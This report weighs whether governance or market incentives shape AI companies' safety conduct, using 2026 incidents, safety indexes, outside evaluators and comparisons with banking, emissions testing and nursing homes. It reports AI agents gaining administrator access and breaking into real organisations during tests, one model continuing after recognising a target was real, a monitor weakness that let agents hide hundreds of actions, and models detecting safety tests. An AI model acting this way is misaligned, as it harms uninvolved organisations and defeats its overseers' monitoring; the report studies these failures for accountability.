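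OpenAI gave up little by ruling out a date it probably wasn't going to meet, though Altman may have been sincere, and a private company has more freedom to absorb a costly delay. Anthropic called for a slower pace in September and sold shares to the public in November, so neither company's attitude to a listing is good evidence of its attitude to safety.

### Anthropic's refusal and Meta's delay

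Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon differs from the other cases because no accident came before it and the government wanted fewer restrictions. The company had a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to drop the exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day.

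The contract would have equalled only about 4 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount in one year. The government's retaliation was a bigger threat because it could scare off other customers, as Anthropic later warned investors. A company that mainly feared the authorities would have agreed to the terms. Anthropic may have gained some goodwill among staff and customers who disliked military AI, but it couldn't have known in advance that this would make up for the loss.

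The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes accept a commercial risk for a principle. But Amodei was defending the limits himself, and no director or trustee is known to have forced him to, so the refusal doesn't show that the company's governance works. It also doesn't show whether Anthropic would delay a stronger model, because it concerned what a customer could do with Claude.

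Anthropic's decisions about training are closer to OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic believed its safeguards prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. By then it had found break-ins by its own models, so it too was partly repairing a failure.

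Meta's case is the one least is known about. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He used it to argue that companies could be trusted to decide for themselves. That may be true of this model, but outsiders can't distinguish the delay from an ordinary late launch without knowing how long it lasted or what the tests found.

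### Why the companies held back

The profit motive could explain at least part of each of OpenAI's training pauses. The agents had caused an outage, gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and reached secrets stored in its cloud systems. A company that cared only about profit would also stop to fix security that bad, since its models are its most valuable property. This probably explains much of the first pause and some of the second. It explains the new alignment training less well, and it can't explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from paying customers.

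Internal rules better explain the two decisions about Astra models. The Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards for the first Astra, and OpenAI added them before release. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the company hasn't published the "bar" that the model missed or named the person who made the decision. Jain explained the decision publicly, which suggests that safety staff had real influence over it. OpenAI concedes that it needs an approach that "extends beyond" the current framework, which didn't anticipate everything. Executives seem to have chosen the break-in pause without a rule requiring it.

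There appears to be no public record of the SSC using its power to halt a release. Paul Christiano joined it on 9 September, less than three weeks before OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but nothing published connects the two events. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of permanently losing control of AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. With him as a member, the committee may well have asked hard questions. Executives may also have withheld the model because they expected the committee to object, in which case its power affected the decision without being used. Anthropic's trust has visibly used its power to choose directors, but it isn't known whether the trust influenced any of the company's decisions in 2026.

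Fear of lawsuits and regulators is also a plausible explanation. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that his office was already examining OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI told the White House about the Astra delay without being asked, as a company hoping to avoid regulation might. But this explanation fits badly with how much OpenAI published, since a cautious lawyer is unlikely to have advised it to admit that staff saw the signs in May. OpenAI had to admit something because Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion, but it didn't have to give that much detail.

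Reputation could explain both the candour and the pauses. OpenAI presents its conduct as proof of character. It says it is committed to slowing or stopping work it can't make safe, and that it "put this commitment into action" when it stopped training. The company gained from being seen to act after a break-in that alarmed customers and politicians. Reputation is a weaker explanation for why it restarted the largest run only after the new controls were in place, because few outsiders could have checked whether they were.

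The remaining possibility is that OpenAI could wait without losing much ground to competitors. Its two training pauses lasted 25 days in all, about a fifth of the four months by which freely downloadable models trail closed ones. When it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, it was also selling a new flagship, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that it had an unreleased model more powerful than Astra. That suggests it was in a comfortable position. This explanation fits August less well, because that delay affected the flagship itself. However, rivals were dealing with break-ins of their own that month, which reduced the competitive risk of stopping for everyone.

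The evidence doesn't isolate one cause. Any large AI company would probably have paused training, given the need for repairs and the publicity. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence for the governance claim, but it is still modest evidence, because OpenAI had other new products to sell and critics it wanted to reassure. No company is known to have accepted a long delay to its best model in 2026 while its rivals moved ahead and nobody outside the company demanded the delay.

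### The claim that no company can slow down alone

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its rivals. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of the essay, Amodei thinks that democracies' perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far they can slow down, and that the more ambitious global agreements are unlikely.

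Altman agreed the same day and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the direction but thought the details needed work. A few days earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

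OpenAI stopped important training twice without waiting for anyone, so the leaders are wrong if they mean that a single company can't slow down at all. They more plausibly mean that a company can't slow down for long without losing its place, and that its slowing down wouldn't make the others slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this version of the claim. The 2026 pauses don't test it, because 25 days is too short to show how a company's customers, staff and investors would react to a year's delay.

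Christiano is more demanding of developers. He agrees that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination at home and abroad, but writes that developers "have a lot of power to unilaterally improve the situation", including by slowing down when necessary. In Gan's model, a company that restrained itself alone still achieved about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. The claim that nobody can act alone can therefore understate what one company can achieve.

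The claim is also convenient for the executives who make it, because it lets them warn of catastrophe and keep building. One way to test their sincerity is to check whether they support rules that would bind every company, including their own. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company might reasonably prefer one national law to many state laws, but an audit requirement would also constrain OpenAI's competitors, which OpenAI says it wants.

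The US government has added to the pressure on AI companies not to pause. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause." An executive trying to organise a slowdown could therefore expect little help from the government, and perhaps hostility.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said on 15 September that the three companies had been in discussions for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver from antitrust law, which forbids some agreements between competitors. Antitrust regulators were already sceptical about granting one. Lehane is probably right about shared safety tests, which leave the companies free to compete. An agreement to delay model releases would be riskier, because to customers it would look like a cartel limiting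 supply.

Altman suggested in September that an agreement to slow development might be close, but the plan that later emerged was narrower. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch a body to set safety standards, without government oversight, and to do so by the end of the year or early in 2027. Common standards could still slow everyone a little if they required expensive tests. But the companies would write the standards themselves, and each would have an incentive to oppose any that delayed its next model.

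On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic, his closest rival, was taking a safe approach. "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," he replied, and added that a race "in the fog of war" was a bad thing. The leaders had endorsed a slower pace two months earlier, but secrecy between rivals makes a shared slowdown harder to sustain, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

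### Outside evaluators, with limits

Embedded evaluators could reduce that uncertainty. OpenAI tried this before Altman made his promise. From 21 July to 11 August, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's monitoring system, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

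The exercise was worthwhile because the evaluators found problems OpenAI had missed. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, so outsiders had to trust the company. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

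On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out what each will do. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests miss and assess the company's monitoring. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will assess OpenAI's safety tests.

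Transluce's work may reveal the most about who decides whether OpenAI releases a model. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to judge whether a model is ready for release. If Transluce can publish cases where safety staff wanted to delay a model, and show what executives then did, outsiders will for the first time have evidence about these decisions that doesn't come only from the company.

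The agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised evaluators in September. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and they can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told WXPR that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An evaluator with that access in May might have seen staff discussing the agents' strange behaviour.

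OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In one improvement already made to the terms, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes a stricter rule for conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

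thezvi welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but thinks they don't meet Altman's pledge. ITPro, by contrast, considers that political pressure forced the company's hand. The evaluators can make it harder for executives to hide a problem from the public, and perhaps from their own board. They can't stop a training run or a release, so their influence depends on somebody with that power reading their reports.

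### The accord and California's lawsuit

OpenAI linked the November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. The accord commits the signatories to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and does not cover how fast companies develop AI. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure.

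The accord can still affect behaviour by giving safety staff a public promise to quote when managers want to skip an audit. It may also have helped produce OpenAI's agreements with evaluators. But Altman had made a stronger promise 17 days before the signing, and by citing the accord instead of that promise, OpenAI measured itself against the easier commitment.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the company announced its evaluators. Bonta called the break-in "the predictable result" of a company culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, including misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices and make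 it give up profits from the conduct he considers unlawful.

In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. That is a fair objection to suing only OpenAI, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI's tests were unsafe. No court had ruled on these claims by mid-November, so Bonta's account of the company's culture remains an allegation. The public record of May and July supports his criticism of OpenAI's oversight better than his view that a desire for growth was the cause.

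The fines in California's lawsuit against OpenAI might be trivial. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. A court might count violations differently, perhaps one for every misled customer, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more than any fine.

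When California's attorney general agreed to OpenAI's new structure in October 2025, he relied on the OpenAI Foundation to supervise the business. A year later he was suing the foundation, one of two named defendants. If the court orders changes, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could gain a legal reason to insist on safeguards that executives consider too slow or expensive.

California has a commercial interest in AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The article adds that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which suggests that depending on the money hasn't made the state unwilling to act.

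The suit may also make AI companies less open. Bonta used OpenAI's own figure of 80 incidents as evidence against it, so another company reviewing its agents' conduct might now count fewer incidents or look less carefully. California could reduce that risk by being more lenient with companies that report their failures than with those that hide them, but a company that discovers a failure first will still have to decide whether to disclose it.

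## Comparisons across AI companies and with other industries

If internal governance makes AI companies safer, those with stronger governance should have better safety records. Checking this requires separate measures of each company's governance and conduct. Published comparisons of AI companies mostly grade what the companies have written down. Banking, vehicle testing and nursing care have enough firms for statistical analysis, but they differ from AI in ways that limit how far their results apply.

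### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and weighted the indicators as they chose. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas.

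No company received a grade above C+. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. The governance claim predicts roughly this order, since the two companies with mission guardians came first.

However, the governance grade is a poor measure of who can stop a release. Only one of its four indicators covers a company's legal structure and mandate. The other three concern whistleblowing, so a company could raise its grade by publishing a better complaints procedure. The experts' comments on safety frameworks are more useful. They noted that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, that Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and that nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which internal body could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

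The area called "current harms" comes closest to measuring conduct. It covers models' results on four sets of safety tests, the companies' record of serious incidents and their military work. The author converted the grades to points and found a correlation of about 0.77 between governance and current harms across the nine companies, where 1 would be a perfect match. This gives the governance claim only limited support, because nine companies are very few and an expert who graded both areas and thought well of a company may have been generous in both. Z.ai and Meta are also clear exceptions. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, got an F for governance and a C- for current harms, while Meta got a D+ and a D-.

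Good written policies didn't guarantee good conduct, even within the governance area. The experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated dissenters in ways that didn't fit their whistleblowing policies. Meta, for example, had a reasonable policy but was enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company.

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Some of its indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the institute, either by answering its survey or by endorsing a 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), five of the nine companies completed the survey. xAI didn't, for the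 first time since the index began, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of that fall may reflect not answering the survey rather than worse behaviour. Mistral, the French company that came last, makes models that anyone can download and said the framework didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

One finding in the index strongly supports the incentives claim. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, even though their legal structures differ widely. Between 2024 and 2026, all four also reversed earlier bans on military use, although Anthropic kept two limits and the Pentagon punished it for doing so.

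Assessments of the framework texts alone give even lower scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against risk-management practice adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could promise much more by adopting practices their peers already include.

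### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check whether companies keep their promises. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, on matters such as testing models and protecting their weights, and Apple joined them in 2024. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

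The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI met 25 of the 30, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Meta 20, while Apple met only 4. The scorers initially disagreed on a quarter of the scores, so the gaps of one or two indicators between the top three mean very little.

| Company | Safety index score | Governance grade | Current harms grade | White House indicators met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
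| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | B- | 24 of 30 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | 25 of 30 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | C | 23 of 30 (as Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | 20 of 30 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | Did not sign |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | Did not sign |

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence, which doesn't prove that the company broke its commitment. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, where some secrecy is sensible. Points can be just as uninformative, since many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either. The researchers also chose to credit helpful steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms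 prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Only one indicator directly concerns the power of safety staff. A company passes if its documents identify a trust and safety team and show that the team has adequate resources or authority. Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, passed. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the most elaborate top-level governance structures, did not. They may have given their teams authority without publishing it, but the result is a reason not to assume that a company with a strong board also has powerful safety staff.

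Wang and colleagues also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The forum publishes advice on safety frameworks, which may have helped. But its members are among the largest and richest developers, with more people to write reports.

Both comparisons rely on companies' own publications because there are few other sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited because the frameworks are new, public information is scarce and no standard audit exists. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results, although they have also invested more in safety than any law required.

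### One testing fault at three companies

The break-ins that came to light in 2026 are evidence of how AI companies behave. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

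In the tests, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left a connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional one's name, reached several hundred rows of its data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

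The same fault had affected other companies. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems during a test by Irregular. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during Irregular's tests in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that in one case the model guessed a password at a real company whose name matched a fictional one.

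The three companies had nearly identical accidents, although one had a trust, one a controlling founder and one a parent company. All three had used the same supplier, so the accidents are closer to one failure observed three times than to three independent failures, and they are weak evidence that structure makes no difference. Checking whether a test machine can reach the internet takes little work, and a company interested only in profit would also want to avoid hacking strangers, so neither the governance claim nor the incentives claim predicts much difference between the three. Better governance might have made a company inspect its supplier more closely, and Anthropic admits that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped.

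The companies differed more in what they disclosed. Anthropic searched for incidents before any victim had complained, and published its findings six days after identifying them. It had told Irregular on 27 July. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular informed all the affected AI companies in late July, so Anthropic's search probably led to the discovery of the other cases. Meta confirmed its incident the day The Information reported it, and promised a full account later. Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal published a story about seven weeks after Irregular's warning. It had notified the authorities, but saw no need to announce the incident because, in its view, its safety checks had worked.

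Anthropic's openness fits its high grades, but Google had a better grade than Meta for sharing information and stayed silent longer. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to speak first. It markets itself as the careful company, so a journalist's discovery of the break-ins would have hurt it more than disclosing them itself. Its report also let it draw a favourable contrast with OpenAI, whose agents had escaped a closed environment. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* draws the same distinction, so the contrast was fair.

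Incident counts can't show which company is safest. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it examined, but Meta and Google haven't said how many runs they examined. Harder testing gives models more chances to misbehave, and a company that never searches its records has no incidents to report. Even Anthropic's large search may have missed something, since the company later reported a fourth incident. The safety index's experts found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, so a clean record there would be weak evidence of safety.

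Descriptions of how the models behaved are just as hard to compare. ETV Bharat contrasts Gemini, which Google said had stopped itself each time, with Claude, which hadn't. The contrast holds for Opus 4.7 but not for Anthropic's newer research model. Readers also have to take Google's word for Gemini's behaviour, whereas Anthropic promised to publish one transcript and was arranging for METR to review all of the transcripts.

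### A body that overrules Meta

Meta has no independent body with power over its AI releases, but it has one for its social networks, the Oversight Board. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) describes how this board of outsiders can order Meta to restore or remove a post. The board has issued more than 200 decisions. By the board's count, Meta has also adopted, in whole or in part, about three-quarters of its more than 300 non-binding recommendations.

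The two writers are members of the board, so they have an interest in its reputation. They still make a useful comparison with Anthropic's trust, whose governing agreement is secret and whose trustees serve terms of only one year. They recommend that members of such bodies have fixed terms and money that the company can't take back, and that they publish reasons for their decisions. The record shows that a founder-controlled company will obey outsiders when doing so barely affects its business. Restoring one post has almost no effect on Meta, whereas delaying its best AI model for six months could drive away customers and researchers.

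### Risk officers in American banks

Banking offers a much larger sample than the handful of leading AI companies. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored 72 American bank holding companies, the firms that own banks, on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected factors such as whether the company had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and whether independent directors on the risk committee had experience in finance.

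Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. They also had lower tail risk, meaning their shares fell less on their worst trading days. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and higher returns on assets in the next. Because the economists measured the score first, it is less likely that a bad year had caused a bank to change its risk management.

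This is better statistical evidence for the governance claim than any available about AI companies. However, cautious chief executives may both appoint powerful risk officers and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officers get credit for the executives' caution. Applying the result to AI is a larger problem. Tail risk threatens a bank's own shareholders, so investors have a reason to support a risk officer who warns of it. They may have no such reason to support a safety officer who wants to delay a model because it might harm people outside the company.

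The method would transfer to AI companies more easily than the result. Researchers could record whether each company's head of safety is a senior executive, whom that person reports to, and how their pay compares with that of the head of product. Those facts would be a better measure of internal governance than whether the company has a whistleblowing policy.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, also from 2013, provides similar evidence for the incentives claim. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Car owners pay private garages to carry out the tests. The owners want their cars to pass, while the pollution affects other people.

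Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. New garages seem to have used leniency to win business from established ones.

The researchers inferred the cheating from patterns in pass rates and didn't watch the inspectors. Garages with many competitors may also have different customers, though the researchers could control for the kinds of car tested. With 28 million tests, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show how much competition matters. The state also limited what garages could charge. A garage that couldn't attract drivers with a lower price had more reason to attract them with an easy test. AI companies can compete on price and quality, so competition may put less pressure on their safety rules than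 it put on these garages' honesty.

The workplace mattered too. In an earlier study, *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* from 2008, Pierce and Snyder followed inspectors who worked at more than one garage. The same inspector passed more cars at a lenient garage than at a strict one. The inspector's character can't easily explain this difference, which suggests that managers can make their staff's conduct better or worse. The study doesn't show how long a strict garage can stay strict when a lenient one opens nearby.

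### Who owns the nursing home

In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell, Constantine Yannelis and Abhinav Gupta used the records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, to study the effect of ownership on American nursing homes. Private equity funds, which buy companies to sell them at a profit within a few years, had bought about 1,700 of the more than 18,000 homes in the data.

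A simple comparison of death rates would have been misleading, because the homes took in healthier patients after the funds bought them. The economists therefore used the distance between patients and homes. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, so some went to a fund-owned home mainly because they lived close to one. For these patients, going to a fund-owned home raised the short-term risk of death by about 11 per cent. Nursing staff and compliance with care standards also declined, which helps explain the deaths.

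The estimate applies only to patients whose choice depended on distance, and it would be wrong if patients who lived near the funds' homes were sicker in ways the records didn't capture. It is still strong evidence that owners can change how safely an organisation behaves when its customers and regulators stay the same, which counts against the view that market conditions determine everything. But the owners seem to have changed the homes by pursuing profit harder, so the study supports keeping some investors out more than it supports adding a safety committee.

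The same problem could distort comparisons between AI companies. If a company with weak safeguards served mostly low-risk customers, a count of harmful incidents would make it look safe, just as healthier patients made the funds' nursing homes look better than they were.

### Volkswagen's engineers, managers and market

Volkswagen's diesel fraud shows how skilled staff, their managers and the market can combine to defeat a safety rule. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three crimes in the United States and to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. According to the facts it admitted, the fraud began in 2006, when engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where diesel was central to the company's plans for growth. The employees involved realised they couldn't design an engine that met the new limits on nitrogen oxides and that enough customers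 would want to buy.

Volkswagen chose software that could recognise an official emissions test. The cars controlled their exhaust properly during the test but much less on the road, where the US Environmental Protection Agency said emissions reached up to 40 times the legal limit. Some employees objected, but a manager decided to continue and told them not to get caught. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of the cars in the United States. It misled regulators for more than a year after researchers at West Virginia University had measured the difference on the road.

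No single cause explains Volkswagen's emissions fraud. The market made an engine that complied with emissions rules unattractive, but executives could have accepted lower sales. The engineers had knowledge that few others in the company had, but they needed a manager's approval. German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018 over failures of supervision in its engine development department. How much the most senior executives knew remained in dispute. American prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, who denied wrongdoing. Volkswagen's plea agreement is limited evidence because the company negotiated its wording.

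Volkswagen's supervisory board represented more than investors' interests. Workers' representatives held half the seats, and the state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of the shareholders' votes. Both had good reason to protect jobs, and neither had powers that would have shown them what the software did. Volkswagen was also not the only carmaker under pressure. Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2022 to a conspiracy involving emissions from its diesels.

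### What carries over to AI

| Setting | Who bears the harm | How outsiders can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Shareholders, and taxpayers after a rescue | Share prices and bad loans |
| Emissions tests | Anyone who breathes the exhaust | A second test of the same car |
| Nursing homes | Residents | Deaths, staffing and inspections |
| AI companies | Users, and people who never chose the product | No agreed measure for the worst harms |

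Hidden quality is the clearest similarity between AI and other industries. A driver can't smell nitrogen oxides, a family can't easily judge a nursing home's care, and a business can't see whether an AI model would behave differently outside a test. The Volkswagen case is a close parallel, because the most capable models can already detect safety tests with high accuracy, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Volkswagen's staff deliberately wrote software that recognised emissions tests, but a model might learn to recognise safety tests in training without anyone intending it, so a company could pass a misleading test in good faith.

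The emissions study also applies wherever an AI company's customers pay for something that harms others. A customer who wants the model to refuse less often is like a driver who wants their car to pass its emissions test. The comparison is weaker for businesses that the model's failures would harm directly.

Managers in these industries, like those at AI companies, depend on experts whose work they can't fully check. Garages may be an exception because the work there is routine. The banks' experience suggests that giving a risk officer high rank and pay may help, but it can't give the officer a reliable test.

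The other industries also had settled standards. Volkswagen broke a numerical limit, so it couldn't dispute the violation for long once researchers had measured the exhaust. The Future of Life Institute found that AI companies' thresholds are rarely quantitative. An AI company might therefore be able to cheat without falsifying anything.

Another difference is that some other industries have outside inspectors. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that established safety-critical fields have internal and external governance that makes precautions enforceable and normal. The risk officers in the banking study worked under government supervisors who could examine the books, which may have given the officers part of their influence. AI companies that copied only the internal governance might get a weaker result. External governance needn't begin with a law, though. Rosenbacke and colleagues point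 out that banking supervision started as an agreement among the banks and became compulsory later.

The biggest obstacle to these comparisons is that the worst harms occur so rarely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weakly governed AI company has a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident each year and a well-governed one has a 5 per cent chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 435 company-years of records from each group, which would take 87 years with five companies in each.

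Near misses, such as the break-ins of 2026, are more frequent and could shorten the wait. But a company that expects to be judged by its near misses has a reason to run easier tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who similarly keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Researchers could compare AI companies' near misses fairly only if an outsider set the same tests for every company and read the results first.
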